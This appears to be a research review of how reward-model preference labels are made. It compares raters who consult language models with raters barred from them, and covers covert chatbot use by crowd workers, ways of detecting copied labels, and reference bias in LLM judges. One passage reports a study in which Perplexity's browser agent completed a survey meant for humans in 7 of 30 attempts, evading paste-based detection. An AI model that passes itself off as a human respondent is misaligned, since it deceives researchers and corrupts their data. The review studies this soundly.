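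Models wrote the tags. In a check of 500 pairs, people accepted 87.4% of the tags for whether a choice was objective, so some matters of taste were probably judged correct or incorrect. People rated the guidelines for individual pairs 4.03 out of 5. Models wrote these guidelines from the conversation, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. If the models could tell which answer had been chosen, a guideline may have favoured the existing label even when it was wrong.

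The team prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded any pair whose better answer the rater could not determine. In some of the ambiguous pairs, the user had asked something vague and both answers requested clarification in slightly different words. Dropping such pairs is sensible because a forced choice would be close to random, but it also removes many of the pairs on which a reference could most easily have changed a rater's choice. The results therefore provide little evidence about how raters use model help when two answers are close in quality.

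### Unaided raters, guided raters and the full protocol

The team had the same raters label three separate sets of pairs under different conditions to find out which kind of help mattered. It then used each set in the first round of its pipeline and measured the resulting reward model's average benchmark score. The starting point was a model trained on the filtered seed data.

| What raters had | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
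|---|---|---|
| No new labels (seed model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Model-written notes and guidelines as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

In a companion test, language models filtered unchecked pairs without human labels. This added 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues say may be due to chance.

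The full protocol clearly did best, with a gain 2.1 points larger than that from notes and guidelines alone and eight times that from unaided labelling. If consulting models had mainly led raters into error, the reward model should have become worse. Its improvement is good evidence that the protocol as a whole made the labels better, at least as these benchmarks measure quality.

The smaller differences are less certain. Before the test, the team trained a reward model on each of the three sets, and the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The unaided raters' gain of 0.4 is smaller than that, and the extra 0.7 from notes and guidelines is barely larger. A difference of 0.6 could not explain the whole 2.1-point increase from there to the full protocol, but it could reduce that increase to 1.5.

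Practice may also have contributed. The same people worked under all three conditions, and Liu and colleagues do not report the order of the conditions. If the full protocol came last, the raters were more experienced by then. Jain and colleagues' unaided fact-checkers also improved with practice.

The 3.2 points also include more than the raters' own work. In the companion test, the team attributed 2.3 points to human curation and 0.9 to showing language models similar gold pairs, which add up to the same 3.2. The comparison between the three conditions is still fair because the rest of the pipeline was the same in each. But the figures measure how much the labels helped after models had used them to label other pairs, not how accurate the labels were.

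The most important limitation for this subject is that the last step gave raters several aids at once: search engines, code execution, verdicts prepared in advance and the freedom to question a frontier model. Running a program can reveal a bug that a rater would have missed even with a reference answer. Search and code execution could account for most of the 2.1 points, and model-written answers may have added little or even done some harm.

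Liu and colleagues tested only the first of eight rounds because repeating the whole nine-month process was impractical. The effect of the raters' tools could have grown in later rounds, as better gold labels improved each new reward model, or shrunk, as the easy corrections ran out. A separate run without human guidance suggests that good human labels became more useful over time. Data filtered with human guidance led that run by 2.5 points after one round and by 4.8 after eight. But this comparison had no group of unaided raters, so it does not show whether the tools also became more useful.

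### Whether raters passed on the models' verdicts

Filtering by models alone added 0.1 points, while the full protocol added 3.2. If raters had simply copied a model, their labels should have been no better than the model's own, so at first sight the raters seem to have contributed a great deal.

But the two conditions may have used different models. In the early stages, the panel of judges included fairly small models, such as Qwen3-14B, while raters could choose among stronger reasoning models and use a search engine. A rater who always copied a strong model with search might also have beaten the panel. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judges' limited ability may explain the poor result, and they could not afford to run the newest frontier models on the full dataset.

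A later test shows that the choice of models matters. The team combined all the language models it had used for labelling, including the stronger ones from the final stage, into a single judge. This judge averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, slightly more than the main 8-billion-parameter reward model, and did particularly well on questions with a correct answer. The gain of 0.1 therefore does not mean that models were poor judges in general. The comparison also needs a group labelled only by the models that the raters could consult.

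The team also relabelled the gold pairs in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the original ones, which came from raters who could consult models.

| Who relabelled the pairs | Match on objective pairs | Match on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and human curation | 87% | 77% |
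| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that combining people and models works best. The argument is partly circular, because people and models together also produced the gold labels. The last method also used other gold labels as examples, so it could reproduce the raters' habits, good or bad.

The table is more useful for testing whether raters copied the models. On both kinds of pair, the gold labels matched the labels of people working without models more often than those of models alone. The difference was larger on subjective pairs, where people matched 76% of the gold labels and models matched 63%. If raters had routinely adopted the models' preferences, the models should have matched more of the gold labels. As with the panel, though, the models that relabelled the pairs may not have been the ones the raters consulted.

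Taking away the language models changed 19% of objective labels and 24% of subjective ones. These figures don't isolate the models' influence, because raters also change some labels on a second look without any help. To separate the two causes, the team would have had to relabel the same pairs with the models still available and count how many labels changed.

### How the benchmarks got their labels

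A higher benchmark score shows better labels only if the benchmark's own labels are sound. If a model had chosen the benchmark's correct answers, raters who deferred to a similar model would seem to produce better labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their benchmarks have synthetic or automatically generated labels.

The table shows where the labels came from and compares two reward models, both built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The new model was trained on the 26 million curated pairs. The earlier one was trained only on the 80,000 seed pairs, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) also notes.

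| Benchmark | Where its labels come from | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | Human votes in Chatbot Arena | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Questions with known answers | 62.5 | 83.4 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness on hard knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding questions | 62.9 | 80.0 |
| RMB | GPT-4's ratings, with human checks | 66.6 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | Small errors inserted into answers, with style controlled | 64.7 | 92.8 |
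| RewardBench | Semi-automatic methods, with human checks | 93.1 | 96.4 |

Copying a model's preferences would help most on the RMB benchmark, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings. The new model's score rose by 19.8 points there, but it also rose by 20.9 on PPE Correctness, where the answers are known, and by 15.1 on human votes. Better agreement with GPT-4 therefore can't explain most of the improvement, and the new model identifies correct answers more often.

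To keep test questions out of the training data, the team also removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. A stricter second search found no further real overlap.

These results cover the finished pipeline, which used far more data than the first-round test. The published figures for that test are averages across benchmarks, so readers can't tell whether the full protocol's 2.1-point gain came from benchmarks based on known answers, human votes or GPT-4's ratings. A gain concentrated in PPE Correctness would point to better fact-checking, while one concentrated in RMB could mean that raters had moved towards the models' preferences.

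On a private test set, Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with human judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that the reward model learned something beyond the preferences of those two models. But Liu and colleagues do not say whether the people who labelled the test set could consult language models. If the labellers could, the reward model may have had an advantage because it was trained on labels made in the same way.

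### Style and the hard cases of RM-Bench

Answers from frontier models tend to be long, polished and heavily formatted, and raters who read many of them might start to reward that style. RM-Bench offers the best evidence against this suspected harm of model help. In its hard cases, the better-styled answer contains an error and the plainer one is correct, so a reward model that favours polish will score below 50%, the level of random guessing.

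On these cases, which were designed to expose a bias towards polished answers, the earlier Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3%, and a larger one with 27 billion parameters scored 42.1%. The new 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5%, and the version with flipped pairs scored 93.5%. If the curated labels had strongly favoured polished answers, training on them should have lowered the new models' scores.

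The improvement extends beyond Llama. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained on the unmodified seed pairs scored 42.4% on the hard cases and averaged 66.9% across all three difficulty levels. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model from the same starting model on their curated data, and it averaged 86.1%. The two teams' training methods may have differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap.

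Other Skywork models trained on the same 26 million pairs scored lower on the hard cases. The version based on Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the Llama version, scored 70.1%, and the smallest Qwen3 version scored 54.8%. Since the training pairs were the same, the labels can't be the only cause of the lower scores. Smaller models probably detect fewer of the errors, and a model that doesn't detect an answer's errors has little besides style to judge it by.

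*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, tested the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 version on real user votes in which the voter had rejected the longer answer even though it was at least as heavily formatted. The reward model matched only 22.9% of these votes. Because the test selects votes that go against length, including some careless ones, even a good model would do worse on it than on ordinary pairs. Still, three of the four other reward models did better, so the curated data did not protect this small model from style bias. The main 8-billion-parameter model was not tested.

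The correction for length may even have been too strong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, among others, on school mathematics problems. They had a model expand correct solutions from an average of 171 words to about 477, then compared both versions with wrong solutions of about 184 words. Several recent reward models, including Skywork's, were less likely to choose the correct solution when it was long. If raters had simply learned to prefer long model-written answers, the reward models would have been more likely to choose it.

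RM-Bench can't show whether a reward model scores a correct answer lower for taking a different approach from a reference, because its answers differ only by a small error and in style. In the earlier Python example, the rater was misled by an answer's resemblance to the reference, not by its polish. A reward model could learn that kind of mistake and still do well on RM-Bench's hard cases.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the writing of particular language models. They calculated how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with the others in a panel, and checked whether reward scores correlated with that measure. The average absolute correlation was between 0.09 and 0.12 for the three Skywork models and 0.10 for an older reward model from another developer, so there is no sign that Skywork's protocol made the problem worse.

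However, the panel contained only open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Skywork's raters mostly consulted GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek models, so the test could have missed a preference for the way those models write.

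## HelpSteer3-Preference: raters forbidden to use language models

Unlike Skywork, Nvidia barred the people who labelled its HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, released in March 2025, from using language models, though they could search the web to check claims. If the raters complied, no reference answer from a strong model influenced the labels.

### The raters and the pairs

The dataset has 40,476 pairs of answers. Seventeen models wrote them, ranging in size from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to Nvidia's own Nemotron 4 with 340 billion, and the two answers in each pair came from different models. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Where a conversation had several turns, Wang and colleagues replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with text from the same 17 models, to keep ChatGPT's writing out of the data.

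Three to five people independently judged each pair on the same −3 to 3 scale as Nvidia's earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset and briefly justified their choice in writing. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. The contractors Scale AI and Translated recruited them, with stricter requirements for three of the four parts of the data.

| Part | Pairs | Extra requirement for raters | Weighted kappa |
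|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | Relevant degree | 0.894 |
| Code (14 programming languages) | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual (13 languages) | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

Overall kappa was 0.890. Wang and colleagues compare this with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but only the new figure includes ties. With ties included, the older dataset scored 0.843, so the improvement is larger than it looks. However, all three figures were calculated on filtered labels, and filtering raises kappa.

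### What the agreement filter does to a dissenting vote

The HelpSteer3-Preference agreement filter removes a pair if any rater says neither answer is valid. It then applies the HelpSteer2-Preference rule, keeping the three closest ratings if they span no more than two points.

A rater who dislikes both answers can therefore veto a pair, but the effect of a rater who disagrees with the majority about which answer is better depends on how many people judged the pair. Suppose two raters give 2 and a third gives −2. The ratings span four points, so the pair is dropped. If a fourth rater also gives 2, the closest three ratings are 2, 2 and 2, so the pair stays and its label doesn't reflect the dissent. With five raters, ratings of 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3 also become a unanimous 2, although two of the five strongly preferred the other answer.

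Some outlying votes deserve to be filtered out. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. But the filter cannot distinguish that person from a programmer who found a bug that everyone else had missed. If raters were shown a flawed reference answer, the dissenter might be the only one who noticed the flaw.

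On matters of taste, the filter also makes the majority preference look more certain than it was. If a developer trained on all five votes in the last example, ignoring their strength, the loss for that pair would be lowest when the reward model gave the favoured answer a 60% chance of winning, or a score gap of about 0.4. The filtered label records only a win, so training on it keeps widening the gap.

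### Reward models trained on the labels

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the data, and on older datasets for comparison. All started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each judged correctly.

| Training data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard cases | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| General, STEM and code parts | 79.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
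| All four parts | 78.5 | 71.9 | 68.9 |
| Code part | 73.5 | 52.2 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 64.5 | 68.6 |
| Skywork's earlier published pairs | 73.6 | 63.3 | 64.9 |

The best earlier reward models scored 70.1 on RM-Bench and 64.3 on JudgeBench. About half of the improvement over them comes from the newer starting model or the training method, since HelpSteer2-Preference also scored much higher in this comparison. The other half, roughly five points on each test, is good evidence that specialists can produce useful labels without language models.

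This is not evidence that unaided raters produce better labels than aided raters. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on labels from raters who could consult frontier models, later scored higher on both tests, but it had far more training pairs. Neither company labelled enough of the same pairs under both rules to show which rule produces better labels.

The ban did not prevent style bias either. The reward model trained on the three English parts chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Raters for both were under the same ban, so the difference must have other causes, such as the contractors, the prompts or the guidelines. The code guidelines, for instance, told raters to consider whether code had enough comments. The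 model trained only on the code labels got 94.0% right on RM-Bench's easy cases, in which the better answer also has the more elaborate style, but barely beat chance on the hard ones.

### Reasons for a ban

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for using human labels instead of GPT-4's. GPT-4's mistakes limit the quality of the data, and it scored only 86.0% on RewardBench. It also tends to give higher ratings to its own answers and to those of models trained to write like it. Finally, OpenAI's terms of use can limit the commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4.

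These are arguments against replacing raters with a model. Applying them to raters who only consult one is an inference, and some apply better than others. The accuracy argument is weaker now because current models are far stronger than GPT-4. It also relies on RewardBench, which the same paper later calls no longer relevant for testing top reward models, partly because GPT-4 chose some of the benchmark's correct answers.

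Legal concerns probably explain more of the ban. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to build competing models, and Nvidia wanted to release data that anyone could use commercially. It chose answer-writing models whose licences allowed this and made a separate agreement with Mistral for two of them. The rater guidelines forbid copying any AI-generated content and name ChatGPT as an example. A justification pasted from ChatGPT would put OpenAI's text into the dataset. It is much less clear whether a score alone counts as output if the rater chose it after reading ChatGPT's answer, and a complete ban avoids the question.

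Another likely reason for the ban is to keep raters' judgments independent. An agreement filter works best when raters make different mistakes, and Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators who see a model's suggestions move towards them. Suppose three raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time, and a developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. If they judge independently, 93% of the kept labels are right. Now suppose each rater copies the same model on a random half of the pairs, and the model is also right 70% of the time. Each rater is still 70% accurate, but only 84% of the kept labels are right, because raters who copy the same mistake agree with one another. More pairs also pass the filter, 53% instead of 37%.

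However, if the model is right 90% of the time, 95% of the kept labels are right, slightly more than with independent raters. The case for using independent raters is therefore strongest where models are no better than the raters, and on questions of taste, where a developer wants to know what people prefer.

### What the ban costs

Because raters could not use language models, Nvidia needed people who could judge the answers themselves, and at least three of them for every pair. The work was slow. Besides a preference label, the guidelines ask raters to score each answer on five scales, explain each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, and justify their final choice in at least ten words. A rater who follows the guidelines therefore writes at least 110 words per pair.

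Specialists still can't check everything, because the guidelines allow only public sources that are not behind a paywall, which rules out much of the technical literature. Raters must also skip prompts that need knowledge of events after July 2024 or ask for medical, legal or financial advice. Some of these exclusions have other purposes, such as safety, but they leave the dataset with little evidence of how unaided raters cope with such prompts.

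Unaided raters may have struggled most with code. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the reward model trained only on the code part was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the one trained only on the STEM part. Wang and colleagues suggest that their code raters also rewarded comments and good style, whereas JudgeBench measures only correctness. Raters may also have missed bugs that using a model or running the program would have exposed. The gap amounts to only five of the 42 coding questions.

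### How often workers use models covertly

Wang and colleagues write that both contractors took several measures to stop raters from using language models, but do not describe them. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, reports that contributors to an earlier project run by Scale AI, one of the contractors, submitted gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes". That project was for Google, in 2023 and 2024, so the report shows only that such rules are hard to enforce.

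The best-known early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke data and a classifier that detects synthetic text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

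Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, provide newer figures from July and August 2025. They surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk or Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. They flagged anyone who admitted using a language model, who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted at least as many times as there were open-ended questions.

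| Platform and version of the survey | People | Suspected of using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5%, estimated differently |

The gap between the platforms is too large to be chance. The effect of the request is uncertain, because the 8% was only four of 50 people and the drop to zero was not statistically significant. Disabling copy and paste seems to have reduced model use, but 29.4% of the responses in that group were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

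None of these people were labelling preference pairs, and HelpSteer3's raters were more carefully selected than Mechanical Turk workers, so 83.7% is a poor guess for them. But Xu and Malkin counted only people who had used a model to write at least one open-ended answer, which would miss someone who only asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on it. Nvidia's written justifications give raters a reason to use a chatbot, but they also give reviewers text to examine.

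Recent accounts suggest that the problem persists among contractors who train leading models. Cox interviewed three people who work on OpenAI's models, two of whom said that contractors had lost their work for using AI. One of the three described seeing it "all the time", and another admitted doing it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models on projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The interviewees are anonymous and their accounts don't measure how common the practice is, since dismissals leave out anyone who wasn't caught.

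According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers should not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Speed may be a misleading sign, because suspected language-model users in Xu and Malkin's survey were slower, with a median of 607 seconds compared with 372 for everyone else, although this difference was not statistically significant.

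Browser agents, which can fill in a form on a person's behalf, may make detection harder. When Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude entered text without triggering the paste or keyboard events that the researchers' checks relied on. When the survey asked for human responses, Claude refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed the survey in 7 of 30.

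### Finding copied labels without any text

A preference label is a single number, so there is no writing style to analyse. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose looking for information in people's labels that a model's labels lack. The developer first has a popular model label some of the pairs, then groups the pairs by the model's choice. Within each group, a simplified version of the score is

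$$\text{score} = P(\text{raters agree on the same pair}) - P(\text{raters agree across two different pairs})$$

When the model prefers the first answer, two raters who copy it always choose the first answer too. Their labels agree with probability 1, whether they come from the same pair or different pairs, so the score is 0. If the raters instead read the answers, they might each choose the first 70% of the time and agree on 80% of pairs. One rater's label on one pair would then match the other's label on a different pair 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), giving a score of 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. These raters are evidently responding to something in the answers that the model's label does not capture.

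The method works best when the developer's sample comes from the same model that the raters used. It can identify people who copy or guess on some of their tasks. Zhang and colleagues concede that the method may need a lot of checking against correct answers to catch people who form their own judgement and then adjust it after seeing the model's. This group includes anyone partly swayed by reading a strong model's answer.

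### Hidden and declared references

If a developer supplies the reference answer and stores it, researchers can measure how closely each candidate resembles it and whether raters favoured the closer one. They can also drop the labels made with the reference or collect them again without it. If a rater secretly consults a chatbot, researchers do not know which labels were affected or what the chatbot wrote. They also cannot assume that the affected labels are a random sample, since raters have most reason to ask a chatbot about the pairs they find hardest.

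A hidden reference can still do less damage overall if few people use one. Suppose three people rate each pair and each independently has the same chance of copying a model. If that chance is 8%, as on Prolific, two or more would copy on about 2% of pairs, and the agreement filter would often discard a lone copier's vote or the whole pair. If it is 83.7%, as on Mechanical Turk, two or more would copy on 93% of pairs, and the filter would mostly discard the votes of people who had read the answers.

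## Model judges given reference answers: what the quality of the reference changes

Experiments on reference answers are much easier to run with LLM judges than with people. A researcher can have the same judge label the same pair with a correct reference, a wrong one or none, and its earlier labels won't affect later ones. The results are only indirect evidence about human raters, but they also matter because developers train models on LLM judges' labels.

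### Questions the judge could not answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested five LLM judges on 200 questions with definite answers. Forty came from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, and experts wrote the other 160 on business and finance. Six models answered every question, and analysts with finance degrees marked each response as correct or incorrect. The researchers then formed 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response and asked each judge which was more correct. They presented each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and counted inconsistent choices as ties.

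Each judge worked under three conditions: with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a reference that people had written or corrected. The table shows how closely three of the judges agreed with the analysts, measured by kappa.

| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | .47 | .64 | .85 |
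| GPT-4o, questions it had answered wrongly | .28 | .14 | .80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all questions | .39 | .52 | .87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it had answered wrongly | .27 | .19 | .80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all questions | .17 | .24 | .56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it had answered wrongly | .16 | .09 | .52 |

Overall, GPT-4o seems to judge better when given its own answers, but only because it usually got the question right. Where it had got the question wrong, its own answer made its judgement worse. That drop is within the margin of error for GPT-4o alone, but all five judges showed one. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that a judge's own answer helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong.

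Krumdick and colleagues emphasise that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with model-written ones. When judges marked one response at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references reached .63, compared with .52 for GPT-4o with its own. When judges chose between two responses, GPT-4o beat Qwen by .64 to .56, with each using the same kind of reference as before. However, Microsoft's Phi-4, which was also worse than GPT-4o at the business questions, reached .77 on pairs with human-written references.

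One weakness is that the analysts could see the same human-written references when they marked the responses. Giving a judge those references would therefore raise its agreement with the analysts even if the references were wrong. This risk is smaller than it would be for chat, because the questions had definite answers and the team verified each business answer at least twice.

The judges also did more than match text. Software that picked the response most similar to the human-written reference reached a kappa of at most .38, while the weakest judge reached .50.

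### Subtle errors and obvious ones

To find out why human-written references worked so well, Krumdick and colleagues varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was .69 with human-written references and .61 with GPT-4o's answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kappa was .50 with a reference answer to an unrelated question, .46 with no reference, and .21 with references that people had edited to reach a wrong answer in the same style.

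Whether the reference was correct therefore mattered much more than who wrote it. A developer could have people check a strong model's answers instead of writing new ones, which should be cheaper.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of what share of model-written references can be wrong before they lower kappa overall. A correct GPT-4o reference raised kappa by .15 and a wrong reference lowered it by .25. If kappa averaged simply across questions, which it does only approximately, the two effects would cancel when 37.5% of the references were wrong.

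Krumdick and colleagues found the same error rate in MT-Bench, where 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references for maths and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent. The original MT-Bench team still found that such references improved its judges' agreement with people, so the break-even point may be higher. If the human voters in MT-Bench saw the same reference solutions, more than a third of those on maths and reasoning could have misled them.

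LLM judges do not always follow a wrong reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 judges to mark answers by whether they matched the reference, then replaced the references with false ones. On science questions, GPT-4o marked 98.5% of answers as instructed when the reference was true and 77.1% when it was false but plausible. When the reference was a random answer to another question, the figure was 49.8%, mostly because GPT-4o rejected answers that matched the false reference. The newer GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with random references.

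Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure because they had instructed the judges to follow the reference. But it would often help someone collecting preference labels, since a judge that rejects an absurd reference will not pass the mistake on to the labels. GPT-5 followed the references more closely, which could even be a disadvantage if the prompt presents a wrong reference as correct, although the study did not test it on choosing the better of two answers.

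The two studies are compatible. Judges were less likely to follow references that clearly contradicted their knowledge from training than references that contained a plausible mistake. They were most likely to follow a false reference when it was their own mistaken answer, which they followed almost as reliably as a true one. A reference from a similar model is therefore most likely to mislead a judge where the two models make the same mistakes.

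### References from a frontier model

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of prompts, including summarising and rewriting. Eleven open models judged 1,385 pairs of answers that people had already labelled. GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of these judges, wrote most of the references. The table shows how often the judges chose the same answer as people did, averaged over five datasets.

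| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference, an existing prompt | 72.3% |
| No reference, the team's own prompt | 73.7% |
| Its own answer, with little guidance | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with little guidance | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's answer, told to pick the more similar candidate | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o's answer, told how to check candidates against it | 79.1% |

The instructions made more difference than the reference. With the same brief guidance, using GPT-4o's answer as the reference instead of the judge's own added only 0.7 points. Better instructions for using GPT-4o's answer added another 5.1 points.

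The judges told to reward similarity did surprisingly well, even though those instructions amount to reference bias. Even the best prompt includes an instruction to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. Rewarding similarity works when the better answer usually resembles GPT-4o's, and the choice of pairs made that likely. The team left brainstorming and open questions out of one dataset, partly because they are more subjective, and kept only the summaries on which human annotators fully agreed. As a result, it tested few pairs in which two different answers could both be good.

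Weaker judges gained the most from references. With the team's own prompts, adding a reference raised Mistral 7B's score from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen 2.5 14B fell slightly, from 83.3% to 82.4%, although Shi and colleagues write that every judge improved significantly. References from weaker models helped less. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.6% with GPT-4o's references, 83.4% with those of a small, older model, and 83.2% with none.

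GPT-4o's accuracy barely rose when it was given its own references, from 86.8% to 87.6%. To see whether better references would help strong judges, an expert rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references for a set of 319 deliberately misleading pairs, without seeing the candidate answers. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 86.8% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 86.7% to 88.6% for GPT-4.1.

This is weak evidence that strong judges need human-written references. GPT-4o's gain is only about five pairs, and the team chose the 23 cases because GPT-4o had misjudged them, so its score on them could hardly fall. The paper's full results also list GPT-4o at 88.9% on this dataset with its own references, which would mean that the human edits did not help it. GPT-4.1's gain is more convincing because the team did not choose the cases based on that model's mistakes.

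Judges also agreed with one another more often when they shared a reference, 81.4% of the time compared with 76.6%. Their accuracy rose too, so in this case the extra agreement reflected better labels. Agreement would probably also rise if the reference were wrong, as with people who see the same suggested label.

### What human-written answers added in 2024

An earlier paper, *HREF*, found that human-written references helped judges more than GPT-4 Turbo's did. It collected four human judgements on each of 1,752 pairs, covering 11 kinds of task. The annotators did not see the references, so, unlike in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, the human labels and the model judges did not rely on the same reference answers.

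Human-written references raised GPT-4's agreement with the annotators from 59.4% to 62.6% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 66.2% to 67.9%, but lowered the smallest judge's. The annotators agreed with one another only 67.0% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. All four judges agreed with the annotators less often when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the references than when humans did.

*HREF* suggests that people's answers offer a different perspective from models' answers. One sign of this is that simple measures of textual similarity worked better with model-written references, probably because models write alike. The judges strongly preferred models' answers when comparing them directly with human answers, but the same human answers improved their judgement when used as references, so a text can be a useful reference even if the judge would reject it as a candidate.

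The benefit depended on the task. For Llama 3.1 70B, agreement rose from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text, but fell from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming and from 58.5% to 55.3% on open questions. A single sample answer may be a poor guide when many different answers are acceptable, although agreement also rose by six points on creative and other free writing, which does not fit this explanation. *RAVEL* (2026), which tested judges on writing tasks, likewise found that a high-quality reference contributed more to their agreement with people than any other aid.

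The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is now mainly of historical interest, because current models write much better answers. Krumdick and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the advantage of human-written references came from their correctness, which a stronger model could match.

### Flawed answers that resemble the reference

A correct reference can still mislead a judge if a bad answer resembles it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested this on 1,056 answer pairs, using references written by DeepSeek-V3. A language model rewrote the worse answer in each pair to resemble the reference in wording and structure, with instructions to keep the answer's original content and faults.

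References raised the accuracy of all six judges by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points on the original pairs and lowered it by 0.2 to 4.5 points on the rewritten pairs. For each judge, the difference between the two effects was roughly three to six points.

Those figures best isolate reference bias. The total fall in accuracy was larger, but much of it had another cause. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy as a judge, for example, fell from 69.2% to 59.7% even without a reference. The rewriting evidently made bad answers more appealing in themselves, and may have improved some of them.

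Li and colleagues then looked at two kinds of bias separately. They use "format bias" for favouring an answer that shares the reference's structure and phrasing, and "solution fixation" for favouring the reference's particular method or content and penalising valid answers that differ. For the maths test, they had a model rewrite faulty Olympiad solutions to imitate either the format or the method of the official solution, while keeping each error in the same step. They then counted how often a judge that had found the error in the original missed it after the rewrite.

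Copying the format made GPT-4o-mini miss 55% of the errors it had previously found, compared with 8% in a baseline without rewriting. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, missed 32%, compared with 8% in the baseline. Copying the method raised DeepSeek-R1's miss rate to 36%, and that of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, from 11% to 47%.

These effects are large, but the published comparison does not include the same rewritten solutions judged without a reference, so the rewriting may simply have made some errors harder to spot. The results for role-playing dialogues are even harder to interpret. The rewriter added two to four key events from the reference dialogue, and DeepSeek-R1's score rose substantially in 43% of cases, against a baseline of 13%. But adding good events can improve a dialogue, so a higher score is not always a mistake.

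The experiment also tested only one half of solution fixation, whether judges overlook faults in answers that follow the reference. It did not test whether they mark down valid answers that use a different approach. In the earlier Python example, the results support the worry that a judge would overrate answer B, which copied the reference's one-line form but lost the original order. They do not show that a judge would penalise answer A for using a loop. But when a judge has to choose between the two, overrating B is enough to produce the wrong label.

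Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable. On the rewritten pairs, references lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by 4.5 points and that of DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, by 1.7. DeepSeek-R1 was still more accurate, at 59.8% against 58.1%, so these results give a developer no reason to prefer a non-reasoning model.

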